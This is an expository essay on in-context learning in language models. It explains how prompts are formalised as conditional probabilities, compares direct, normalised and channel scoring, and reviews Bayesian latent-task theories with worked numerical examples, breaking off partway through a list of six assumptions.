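# In-context learning as conditional text generation: what the formal definition assumes about task descriptions and demonstrations

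## How a prompt is written as a conditional probability

In-context learning means getting a language model to do a task by specifying it in the input, without changing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). To sort film reviews into positive and negative, a user can type an instruction, a few labelled reviews, or both, and then an unlabelled review. The model continues the text, and the continuation is its answer. With a different input, the same model translates sentences or answers trivia questions.

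Researchers usually write in-context learning as the conditional probability of an output given the instruction, the examples and the new case. This formula can be read as assuming very little, or as assuming a good deal about what the model does with its examples, and readers can easily switch between the two readings without noticing.

### What a language model computes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over "a", "located" and thousands of other tokens. Models that predict each token from the tokens before it are called autoregressive.

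The probability of a longer continuation follows from the chain rule of probability, which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use to set up the whole subject. If c is the text so far and the continuation y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × ... × P(yₙ | c, y₁, ..., yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "very" a probability of 0.2 after some context, and gives "good" a probability of 0.3 after the same context plus "very". The probability of "very good" after the original context is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Every factor is at most 1, so longer continuations tend to be less probable, which complicates comparisons between candidate answers of different lengths. The product also treats context and continuation as the same kind of text, divided only where the user stopped typing. Xiao and Zhu use separate letters for the two but point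 out that both belong to one continuous sequence.

To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Always picking the most probable next token may not produce the most probable whole continuation, because a probable first token can be followed by only improbable ones.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of its training text. Most models that the public uses are instruction-trained, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions, using worked examples, human preferences or rewards. The chain rule holds for both kinds, but their probabilities mean somewhat different things. A base model's probabilities estimate how likely each continuation is in text like its training text. Training on preferences or rewards raises the probability of responses that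 score well, so the resulting probabilities no longer estimate frequencies in any body of text.

The link to tasks comes from the older idea of conditional text generation, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, define as taking an input text x and generating another text y. For example, x might be a Finnish greeting and y its English translation. A traditional system learns P(y | x) from many input-output pairs collected for one task. Prompting instead starts from a general model of text and arranges the input so that the desired y is a likely continuation. Liu and colleagues add that the choice of prompt affects both accuracy and which task the model performs.

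### The GPT-3 definition

In 2020, researchers normally adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant further training on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights, and tested it without fine-tuning. In the paper's definition of in-context learning, the model receives a natural-language instruction, a few demonstrations of the task, or both, and has to complete further instances "simply by predicting what comes next".

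"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" compares three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only a description of the task. In the one-shot setting, it also gets one demonstration. In the few-shot setting, it gets the description and as many demonstrations as fit into its input, typically 10 to 100, since GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The paper's few-shot example begins with "Translate English to French:", followed by pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese =>".

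The first line of that example is the task description. Each English phrase with its French translation is a demonstration, and "cheese" is the query, the new input for which the model must produce an output. The arrow and line breaks belong to the template, the fixed wording that turns a demonstration or query into text. Brown and colleagues used "prompt" for the last item alone, but researchers now use it for the entire string that goes into the model, according to *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024). The broader meaning fits the formula better because the model conditions on the whole string.

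Schulhoff and colleagues found what look like two definitions of in-context learning in the GPT-3 paper: the broad one above, which they adopt, and a later phrase that equates the term with the few-shot setting. Many later papers mean only the few-shot case, so two results can seem to conflict when they concern different things.

In a footnote to the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues call the general method meta-learning. Training is the outer loop, in which the model acquires skills, and in-context learning is the inner loop, in which it applies them to one input. They write that their terms should "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it processes the prompt or recognises patterns from its training, so the original definition specifies the set-up and deliberately leaves the mechanism open.

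Their evaluation procedure involved several choices beyond the conditional probability itself. For each test item, they drew K demonstrations at random from the task's training set and separated them with one or two line breaks. Where a separate development set existed, they tried a few values of K on it and kept the best. On multiple-choice tasks, they compared the per-token likelihood the model gave each option, to correct for length. For two-way classification, they gave the options meaningful names, "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. For free-form answers, they used beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at once (four, in their case) and so reduces the risk of committing to a likely first token that has only unlikely continuations.

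Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that the answer must be a single final word, so a language model also gives probability to other sensible continuations. They recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank items and put several solved ones in front. GPT-3 then reached 86.4% accuracy, against 76.2% zero-shot. With a single demonstration it got 72.5%, worse than with none, and they suggest that the model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. The zero-shot prompt had a different format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Still, a plausible explanation for the gain is that the demonstrations showed the form of the answer, which is much less than teaching the model how to find the right word.

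### From the definition to a formula

Textbooks compress all this into a sentence: a pretrained model can generate the output of a task, without any parameter update, conditional on an input sequence that contains the task description, some input-output examples and the new input. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, spell it out in symbols. There is a query x, a set of candidate answers Y = {y₁, ..., yₘ}, and a context

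C = {I, s(x₁, y₁), ..., s(xₖ, yₖ)}

where I is the task description, each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a demonstration, and s writes the pair out as text according to a template. A scoring function f, computed with the model M, gives each candidate a number, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest one:

P(yⱼ | x) ≜ f_M(yⱼ, C, x)

ŷ = argmax P(yⱼ | x), taken over all yⱼ in Y

The sign ≜ means "is defined as", and argmax returns the candidate for which the quantity is largest. The left-hand side omits C even though the value depends on it, so P(yⱼ | C, x) would be more explicit.

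The task description I is optional, and without it the demonstrations alone have to specify the task. If there are no demonstrations (k = 0), the description has to specify it. The survey's verbal definition requires "a few examples", so it excludes this zero-shot case even though the formula allows it. Schulhoff and colleagues remark that their own definition differs from the survey's. Dong and colleagues also allow a variant in which every demonstration includes its own copy of the instruction. Both versions treat the description as part of the context, just like the examples. The formula doesn't specify whether descriptions and demonstrations have the same function, or which should prevail if they disagree.

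The curly brackets are more misleading. They denote a set, and a set has no order, whereas a language model reads a sequence. Hao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Prompting*, write the same definition more carefully. They turn each pair into a piece of text dᵢ with a template such as "Sentence: ... Sentiment: ...", and join the pieces in order, d₁ ⊕ d₂ ⊕ ... ⊕ d_N, where ⊕ means "followed by". Three demonstrations can stand in six orders. As a set these are one object, but as prompts they are six different inputs, and nothing in the arithmetic obliges the model to give them the same answer. (Large models often do not, as tests of their probabilities show.)

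Using a language model as a sentiment classifier requires choosing label words to stand for the categories, because the model outputs tokens. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate stage, since several words ("excellent", "fabulous", "wonderful") may all stand for one category. If the model can instead generate any text, the label may have to be extracted from its answer. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, a model asked for the polarity of a restaurant review replies with a whole sentence saying that the text is negative, and another program has to extract the label. Comparing only the probabilities of the label words avoids this step, but it ignores everything else the model might have written.

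### One prompt, three scores

Consider this prompt:

> Classify each review as positive or negative.
>
> Review: A dull script and worse acting. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: I laughed from start to finish. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: Long, but it has its moments. Sentiment:

In a made-up example, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.42 as the next token and "negative" 0.28. Direct scoring compares these probabilities without adjusting them, so the answer is "positive". The two don't add up to 1 because the remaining 0.30 is spread across other tokens, such as "mixed", "neutral", and "Positive" with a capital letter.

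Given only the cue "Sentiment:", the model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "positive" and 0.10 to "negative". "Positive" would then be more likely before the model had read any review, perhaps because that word follows the cue more often in its training text. Normalised scoring corrects for this by dividing each word's probability under the full prompt by its probability under the cue alone. The result is 0.42 / 0.30 = 1.4 for "positive" and 0.28 / 0.10 = 2.8 for "negative". The answer becomes "negative" because the full prompt raised its probability by a larger factor, although the model and its response to the full prompt are unchanged.

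There is a reasonable case for dividing each option's probability after the prompt by its probability after a bare cue, although the probabilities alone cannot settle which answer is right. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a model spreads its probability over every possible string, including different strings that mean the same thing. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle", a model may put a lot of probability on "bathtub", which is a fine answer but not an option. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", which is already a rare phrase, so "puddle" can score highest. Dividing compensates for the rarity. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But accuracy fell from 57.6% to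 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, and from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier of two sets of school science questions. Brown and colleagues had already used a similar division, with "Answer:" or "A:" as the cue, but only on three datasets where it helped on development data.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing strings cannot have changed a result if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the invented example, the gap is 0.14 and the competing strings' total probability is 0.30, so they could have changed the result. The paper also finds that the remedy of getting a model to put more probability on the listed options does not reliably improve accuracy.

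Channel scoring turns the question round. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, put the label before the review and ask how probable the text of the review is after each label. Their justification is Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every label, so it does not affect the ranking. Min and colleagues also assume all labels are equally probable beforehand, which leaves only P(x | y) to compare.

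Suppose that all the invented probabilities came from one consistent joint distribution, with prior probabilities of 0.30 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". Then by Bayes' rule P(x | y) is proportional to 1.4 for "positive" and 2.8 for "negative", so the review is twice as probable after "negative", and channel scoring agrees with normalised scoring. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.42 and 0.28 again, which restores "positive". In this idealised case the entire disagreement between direct and channel scoring comes from treating the labels as equally likely. Real language models compute the channel score from a text in a different order, and training on next-token prediction does not guarantee that the probabilities from the two orders are consistent.

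The choice of scoring method can greatly affect accuracy. Min and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large, a much smaller forerunner of GPT-3, with 16 demonstrations on eleven classification datasets. On SST-2, a two-way sentiment test on film reviews where guessing gets about 50%, direct scoring averaged 58.9%, normalised scoring 66.8% and channel scoring 85.0%. Without demonstrations, normalised scoring did better than channel scoring, at 80.3% against 77.1%. Across the datasets, the strongest few-shot channel method beat the strongest direct one by 3.1 points in average accuracy and by 7.2 points in worst-case accuracy over different wordings and samples. GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, and I would not expect gaps this large in current systems.

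"Normalised" can refer to more than one quantity. Min and colleagues keep the demonstrations in the denominator and blank out only the query, so their ratio measures what the query adds. Dividing by the label's probability after a bare "Sentiment:" measures what the whole prompt adds, including the description and demonstrations. Dong and colleagues list another rule based on perplexity, a per-token measure of how improbable a text is under the model, which they apply to the entire sequence with each candidate filled in. If the label comes last and all the labels have the same number of tokens, this rule gives the same ranking as direct scoring. The extra computation is useful when the template has text after the label. A report that a model "predicts" a label by in-context learning is therefore incomplete unless it includes the scoring rule.

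### When the formula becomes a claim

In direct scoring, the simplest case, the result is written as P(y | C, x). This expression describes the computation of every autoregressive model, which takes in a prompt and outputs a distribution over continuations. It applies to GPT-3, to a network with random weights, and even to a crude model that looks only at the last word of its input, for which P(y | C, x) is well defined but does not vary with anything earlier in C. No experiment could contradict the formula in this sense, and a model's strong performance from three demonstrations does not confirm it. *Nested Learning* (2025) makes the related point that the definition of Brown and colleagues is broad enough to apply to any language model, whatever its architecture or training objective.

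The notation P(y | C, x) leaves open how the output y depends on the context C. In ordinary statistics, when we estimate the probability of rain given dark clouds, we treat the clouds as evidence about the weather. Readers may naturally interpret "given" the same way here, with the demonstrations as evidence from which the model infers the task. That interpretation adds a claim about how the model uses the context, and the claim could be false.

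Several formal accounts add an assumption about the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) defines the distribution of outputs given the context as inference over latent concepts, which are unobserved variables behind the text. Bayesian theories of in-context learning develop this idea. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) makes a milder assumption about the examples, that the demonstrations and the query are independent draws from one distribution that defines the task. If so, the order of the demonstrations carries no information about the task, and an ideal predictor would ignore it, though an actual model might not.

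*A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (2026) goes further by assuming that each answer depends on its own input and a task parameter α, and not on the other inputs. In this account, the language model uses the demonstrations to estimate α, then samples an answer to the query from the conditional distribution for that estimate. Pretraining has fixed this distribution for every possible α, so the demonstrations can affect only the estimate. This account of what the model inferred would be wrong if the model picked up from its demonstrations a rule that corresponded to no stored α, or if it copied a label from the nearest demonstration without estimating anything about the task. P(y | C, x) would still describe the computation correctly in both cases.

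The word "learning" is ambiguous in the same way. Schulhoff and colleagues call "learn" misleading because in-context learning can be mere task specification, in which the prompt only selects a skill that was already in the training data. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a different objection, that a deployed model does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense because its parameters stay frozen while it generates text. I think this second objection is mostly about vocabulary. Nobody disputes that the weights are fixed, and Brown and colleagues put "learning" in quotation marks when they described curves that rise with the number of demonstrations. The objection from Schulhoff and colleagues is more substantial because it concerns a factual question that the GPT-3 footnote left open, which is whether a model uses the prompt to identify a task it already knows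 (task recognition) or works out from the demonstrations an input-output rule it had not stored (task learning). P(y | C, x) describes the output equally well in both cases, so the formula does not distinguish between them.

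## Theory: the task as a hidden variable that the model infers

Bayesian theories of in-context learning add to P(y | C, x) the claim that the model infers the task from the prompt. They suppose that an unobserved task, θ, produced the demonstrations and also governs the query. The model's output should then match the prediction of a reasoner who has read the prompt but doesn't know θ.

Suppose that the writer of a prompt labelled film reviews either normally or flipped, with "positive" and "negative" swapped. The *prior* is the probability of each latent task before anyone reads the prompt, say 0.99 for normal labelling and 0.01 for flipped. The *likelihood* is the probability of the demonstrations under each task. If the writer mislabels 10% of reviews under either rule, a rave review labelled "negative" has a likelihood of 0.1 under normal labelling and 0.9 under flipped. Bayes' rule multiplies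 prior by likelihood, giving 0.099 and 0.009, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The *posterior* probabilities are therefore 0.917 for normal labelling and 0.083 for flipped.

To predict the label of a query, the reasoner averages over the tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability given the demonstrations D:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | D), summed over all θ

For a second rave review, the probability of "positive" is 0.917 × 0.9 + 0.083 × 0.1 = 0.83, down from 0.89 before the odd demonstration. This average is called the *posterior predictive*, and the reasoner can compute it without deciding which task is right.

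A network could output these probabilities without applying Bayes' rule. If training text came from a mixture of latent tasks, the posterior predictive would be the best possible next-token prediction, so a flexible enough model trained to predict the next token would approach it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as amortized Bayesian inference, meaning that the network learns during training to map prompts directly to predictions. The drawback is that the network inherits whatever assumptions the training mixture contained.

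### A model of documents and prompts

Lists of demonstrations look little like ordinary documents, so it is odd that a model trained on documents can use them. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is possible in a simplified model of text.

In their model, every training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. The latent task (they call it a concept) fixes the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Nature draws θ once per document and keeps it to the end:

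p(o₁, ..., o_T) = ∫ p(o₁, ..., o_T | θ) p(θ) dθ

The paper's example is a short biography, in which a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation. Because the hidden variable θ stays fixed throughout a document, the early text contains information about the rest, and a model needs to use that information to predict well.

All the examples in a prompt share one task θ*, but each starts from a newly drawn hidden state. Each example has L tokens, of which the last is the output and the rest are the input. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples. One prompt in the paper consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word.

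In a real biography, "German" is followed by a word like "physicist" and hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the correct θ. Standard theorems on posterior convergence assume that observations are independent or come from the same distribution as the model, and a prompt meets neither condition.

### Why the proof goes through

Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits the training distribution exactly, so they can analyze the conditional probabilities of the mixture without considering the network. They also assume that θ* belongs to the family of training tasks. Only special hidden states emit the delimiter, and bounds on the probability of reaching those states keep delimiters from being much more likely under a competing task. Otherwise, every line break would count as evidence for the wrong task. The distribution from which examples start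 must be close to what normally follows a delimiter under θ*, and how close depends on the margin between the best and second-best answers. The remaining conditions put lower bounds on various probabilities so that the abrupt jumps in a prompt, though unlikely, are never impossible.

The proof compares each competing task with θ*. Write Sₙ for the n demonstrations with their delimiters, and define

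rₙ(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(Sₙ, x | θ) / p(Sₙ, x | θ*) ]

Here rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood advantage of θ over θ* per demonstration. In the posterior predictive, each θ has a weight proportional to p(θ) × exp(n × rₙ(θ)). If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative value, the weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. At −0.5, for instance, ten demonstrations cut the weight of θ relative to θ* by a factor of about 150, and twenty by about 22,000.

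The hard part is showing that rₙ does become negative, because successive examples are not independent under a hidden Markov model. Delimiters help here. Seeing one reveals that the process is in one of the delimiter states, which limits how much the earlier examples can affect the next. The likelihood of the whole prompt is then roughly the product of the likelihoods of its examples, with a bounded error for each. This leads to the *distinguishability condition*, which must hold for every θ other than θ*:

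KL₁(θ*‖θ) + ... + KL_L(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Each term on the left is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse, on average, θ predicts the j-th token of an example than the prompt's own distribution does. The sum of these terms is the evidence against θ in one example. The terms on the right bound the error from the abrupt start and from the delimiter.

By Theorem 1, if the condition holds, the most probable answer under the training distribution becomes the most probable answer under the prompt distribution as n grows without limit, and the error rate falls to the lowest any predictor could reach. Every token of an example, including those in the input, adds to the left-hand side of the condition while the right-hand side stays the same, so longer examples make tasks easier to tell apart.

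Two further theorems cover tasks that are too similar to satisfy the condition. They bound the excess error by a quantity that shrinks roughly as 1/L, provided that either the output probabilities vary smoothly with θ or the query length varies at random. Tasks that the prompt can't separate lead to similar predictions, so confusing them adds limited error.

The result is an existence proof for a mechanism, and its reach is narrower than the title of the paper suggests. It concerns the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, whereas prompts usually have a handful. The exact-fit assumption is also a strong one. Training rewards accuracy on typical text, and these prompts are atypical by construction, so a model could match its training distribution very closely on average and still assign poor probabilities after a prompt. (The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on synthetic text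 fit it only approximately.)

The theorem also leaves out task descriptions, such as "Classify each review as positive or negative." Its prompt contains only demonstrations, delimiters and a query.

### Adding the task description

Bayes' rule extends easily to a prompt with a description I and demonstrations D:

p(θ | I, D) = p(θ) × p(I, D | θ) / p(I, D)

The denominator is the same for every θ, so it only rescales. The chain rule splits the remaining likelihood into p(I | θ) × p(D | I, θ). Up to this point, only the rules of probability are involved. The next step is an assumption: once θ is fixed, the demonstrations are independent of each other and of the description. This *conditional independence* gives

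p(θ | I, D) ∝ p(θ) × p(I | θ) × Π p(xᵢ, yᵢ | θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and Π multiplies over all the demonstrations. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, use this factorisation with an extra factor for the query's input. They point out that earlier theory typically omitted the instruction or absorbed it into a fixed prompt format.

Conditional independence means that the demonstrations are related only through the task. A reader who doesn't know the task still learns something from the first pair about the second, which is why demonstrations are useful. People who write prompts often violate the independence assumption. Someone who has just picked a positive review may pick a negative one for balance, and someone whose instruction mentions sarcasm may add two sarcastic reviews to illustrate it. Multiplying the factors then counts some of the same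 evidence more than once.

Repeated instructions raise the same problem. If every demonstration includes a copy of the same instruction, multiplying by p(I | θ) once per copy would count the same evidence many times. Tong and colleagues treat identical copies as a single piece of evidence, and independently chosen paraphrases as separate pieces.

Suppose training never paired an instruction with the intended task, as when a speaker of Indian English writes "revert" to mean "reply" and the model has seen the word mostly in code, where it means "undo". If p(I | θ*) is exactly 0, the posterior probability of the right task is also 0, whatever the demonstrations show. Tong and colleagues avoid this by extending the likelihood ratio continuously from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, through the space of vectors that represent tokens. For a fixed instruction, the error of this extended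 predictor still falls exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. They acknowledge that the training distribution does not determine the extension, so a real model may or may not behave this way.

Rescaling p(θ) × p(I | θ) gives p(θ | I), so the description can equally well be treated as part of the prior. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) uses this form as its starting point. In its model, a description has a *specificity*, which is how much it narrows down the task, and a *reliability*, which is the probability p that it concerns the right task. The prior is then p × Q_desc + (1 − p) × Q₀, where Q_desc is the distribution over tasks that the description indicates and Q₀ is the distribution without it.

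They work this out for linear regression, where a task is a list of d numerical weights and a demonstration is an input with a noisy weighted sum as its output. The value of a description is the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error as much. For an ideal Bayesian predictor with little other knowledge, a fully reliable description is worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations, where the precision c is the inverse of the variance it leaves in each weight. With d = 5 and c = 100, this is about 106. If one description in ten concerns the wrong task, the same description is worth only 4.7 demonstrations before any have been seen, because nothing yet shows whether it applies. After 100 demonstrations, which help show whether it does, it is worth a further 83.5. English instructions don't have a known precision, so these figures show how the quantities trade off in principle but can't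 be applied to real prompts.

### Whether the inputs count as evidence

The factor for each demonstration splits in two:

p(xᵢ, yᵢ | θ) = p(xᵢ | θ) × p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Some theories, including *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, keep only the second part and drop p(xᵢ | θ). This makes no difference if every task has the same distribution of inputs, because the factor then cancels. If the distributions differ, dropping it discards evidence. Suppose a film review is five times as probable an input for sentiment labelling as for spam detection. Four unlabelled reviews then raise the odds of sentiment labelling over spam detection by a factor of 5⁴ = 625 in the full version, but leave the odds unchanged in the conditional version.

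A good argument for the conditional version is that users often choose their examples deliberately, and the full version would treat a deliberate choice as a random draw. The conditional version also remains valid when one input depends on those before it. However, models may use the inputs as evidence about the task, and this sometimes leads to mistakes. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one demonstration of translation from English to Korean, in which the English sentence was a question about the colour of an apple. The query was a similar question about a banana. GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. Lin and Lee attribute this to the question retrieving the skill of answering questions. This is a single prompt and an old model, but it illustrates how inputs could point to the wrong task.

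The two versions also lead to different expectations when the labels are random. In the full version, the reviews themselves are still evidence that the task is sentiment labelling. In the conditional version, the labels are the only evidence in the demonstrations, so random labels leave the model with its prior, the task description and contradictory data.

### What flipped and random labels should do

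Normal and flipped sentiment labelling take the same reviews as inputs, so the input probabilities cancel and both versions give the same answer. With the numbers from the start of this section, each flipped pair multiplies the odds in favour of the flipped rule by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

| Flipped pairs in the prompt | Odds, flipped to normal | Probability of the flipped rule | Probability of a flipped answer to the query |
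|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

One flipped pair makes little difference, but three are nearly decisive. A description changes the starting odds. If someone who labels normally is ten times as likely to give the ordinary instruction as someone who flips the labels, the odds against flipping start at 990 to 1, and it takes roughly one more flipped pair to reach the same odds as before. *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* instead has the language model use maximum likelihood, which has no prior and selects whichever parameter makes the observed answers most probable. Restricted to these two rules, it would switch to the flipped one after a single flipped pair.

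The prior of 99 to 1 is invented, and at a million to one the flipped rule would need seven pairs to become the more probable one. A model whose predictions don't change after a few flipped labels could therefore still be doing correct Bayesian inference with a strong prior. That explanation would be less plausible if several hundred flipped labels had no effect.

Now take sixteen pairs, eight labelled correctly and eight incorrectly. Eight factors of 9 cancel eight factors of 1/9, the odds stay at 99 to 1 for normal labelling, and the reasoner answers the query as if the demonstrations were absent. (An exact split is a lucky case. If a coin decides each label, ten or more of the sixteen will be wrong in about 23% of prompts, and the flipped rule then leads by at least 66 to 1.)

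The outcome changes if the reasoner also considers a third hypothesis, that the labels are unrelated to the inputs. Under this hypothesis each label has a probability of 0.5, so the likelihoods of the sixteen pairs are

- unrelated labels: 0.5¹⁶
- normal labelling: 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸

The first is about 3,500 times the second. Even if unrelated labels started out a hundred times less probable than normal labelling, they would end up 35 times more probable, and the probability of the correct answer to the query would fall from 0.89 to about 0.51. Evenly split labels have no effect on the answer when there are two hypotheses, but with three they leave the reasoner almost guessing.

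Both reasoners apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same prompt and agree on the relative prior odds of normal and flipped labelling, but they consider different sets of hypotheses. Adding a fourth hypothesis, that the demonstrations contain errors but the query still deserves a correct answer, would be easy and would restore the original behaviour. This dependence on the choice of hypotheses is a serious weakness in the Bayesian account as an explanation of large models, because nobody knows which hypotheses they have learned from the training text. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) raises the same problem in practical terms, noting that users neither know nor control the implicit latent variable. It proposes training a model to read several related datasets in its context, which then convey the prior.

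*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several definitions of the latent concept, including the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model and the topics of a topic model, and suggests that any latent information that helps in-context learning is a good choice. Such a broad definition makes it convenient to build theories, but it also makes them hard to refute. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the training data, so that the possible tasks are known, or by testing consequences that hold for every set of hypotheses, such as the martingale property (roughly, that predictions should not drift in a foreseeable direction as data arrive).

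### Finite prompts, and learning as well as recognition

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replaced the infinite limit with finite bounds. They adapted the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework. Their version requires that, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some number of training examples and some number of demonstrations bring the error within ε of the best achievable with probability at least 1 − δ. They proved that both numbers grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Their result covers many kinds of mixtures, not only those of hidden Markov models, and allows for imperfect training.

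The central lemma bounds how probable the prompt is under a wrong task, relative to the right one. With high probability, the ratio is below

exp( −(n/2) × (Δ − 8 log(1/(c₁c₂))) )

Here Δ is the smallest divergence between the right task and any other, c₂ is a lower bound on the probability of any token under any task, and c₁ measures how close successive examples are to being independent, with 1 meaning fully independent. When Δ is large enough, the ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations n.

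The lemma holds even if the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, because changing a one-token label can alter an example's likelihood by a factor of at most 1/c₂, and the lemma requires Δ to be large enough to offset this change. Wies and colleagues conclude that in their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

That conclusion depends heavily on the requirement. Two tasks that share their inputs and differ only in a one-token label can have a divergence of at most log(1/c₂), which is always below the threshold. The lemma therefore never applies to a choice between normal and flipped labelling. It covers tasks that differ much more, where most of the evidence can come from the inputs, so it is unsurprising that scrambling the labels does little damage. The treatment of imperfect training also relies on a demanding assumption, that the model's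 next-token probabilities are within ε of the true ones after every possible context, however rare.

These proofs also assume that the model can tell where one example ends and the next begins. Abernethy, Marinov and colleagues (2023), in *A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks*, drop this assumption. In their account, the model first finds the pair of delimiters that divides the prompt into the most plausible pieces, then looks for a rule consistent with all the examples. The number of examples needed for the first step grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate delimiters. They prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could carry out both steps for rules that copy or add up a few input tokens, but not that ordinary training would produce such a network.

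Bayesian inference is sometimes equated with task recognition, as if a Bayesian model could only choose from a list. Lin and Lee show that this is a mistake. Their tasks are linear functions that fall into groups, and each group is a bell-shaped cloud around a typical function with its own typical inputs. Demonstrations have two effects on the posterior. *Re-weighting* changes the probability of each group, and *shifting* moves the centre of each group towards the function that the demonstrations follow. The prediction for a query x is

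x · (π̃₁w̃₁ + ... + π̃_M w̃_M)

where π̃ₘ is the updated probability of group m and w̃ₘ its updated centre. When the groups are tight and the demonstrations few, re-weighting dominates and the model in effect retrieves a known task. With many demonstrations, all the centres converge on the demonstrated function, even if it was not typical of any group. A single calculation yields both recognition and learning, so evidence that a model learns a new rule is not by itself evidence against the Bayesian account.

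Lin and Lee use the model to explain why a few demonstrations can be worse than none, as with GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA after one demonstration. With only a few examples, the language model may retrieve the wrong group, and further examples correct the mistake. Xie and colleagues had suggested that the prompt's unfamiliar structure is distracting at first. Both explanations predict the dip, so the LAMBADA result doesn't favor either one.

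A second, more distinctive prediction is that if the demonstrations follow a rule close to a familiar one, performance on the familiar rule should first improve and then deteriorate as demonstrations are added. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 demonstrations of a biased form of addition and scored its answers against both rules. The error rate under ordinary addition fell from 75.0% with no demonstrations to 33.9% with two, then rose to 85.1% with sixteen. Under the biased rule, it fell from 100% to 16.8%. This is the expected sequence of retrieval followed by learning, but a model that reached the same answers in another way, such as by adjusting an internal fit through something like gradient descent, might also show it.

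The error falls faster when θ comes from a finite list of clearly different tasks than when it is continuous. In the finite case, the probability of the wrong tasks falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, n. A continuous θ always has alternatives arbitrarily close to the true value, which are harder to rule out. In *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, the expected divergence between the true and inferred distributions of the answer shrinks as 1/n. The size of the error also depends on how well the demonstrations constrain the aspects of θ that matter for the query.

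*In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* does not specify a form for θ. It holds the number of demonstrations fixed, lets the number of training tasks grow, and bounds the error in estimating the label probabilities given the whole prompt. Transformers reach the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, but under suitable assumptions so do multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network without attention. The training data in this theory are themselves prompts made of labelled examples, so the mismatch between documents and prompts that Xie and colleagues address does not arise. The bounds are therefore cleaner but less informative about models trained on ordinary text.

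### Six assumptions that evidence could count against

Together, these theories add six assumptions to the conditional probability to explain in-context learning. No single paper makes all of them in the same form.

1. **A single task governs the prompt.** One θ produces every demonstration and the answer to the query. It would count against this if a model carried out two different tasks at once from one prompt, or followed the demonstration most similar to the query when the rest pointed to another rule.

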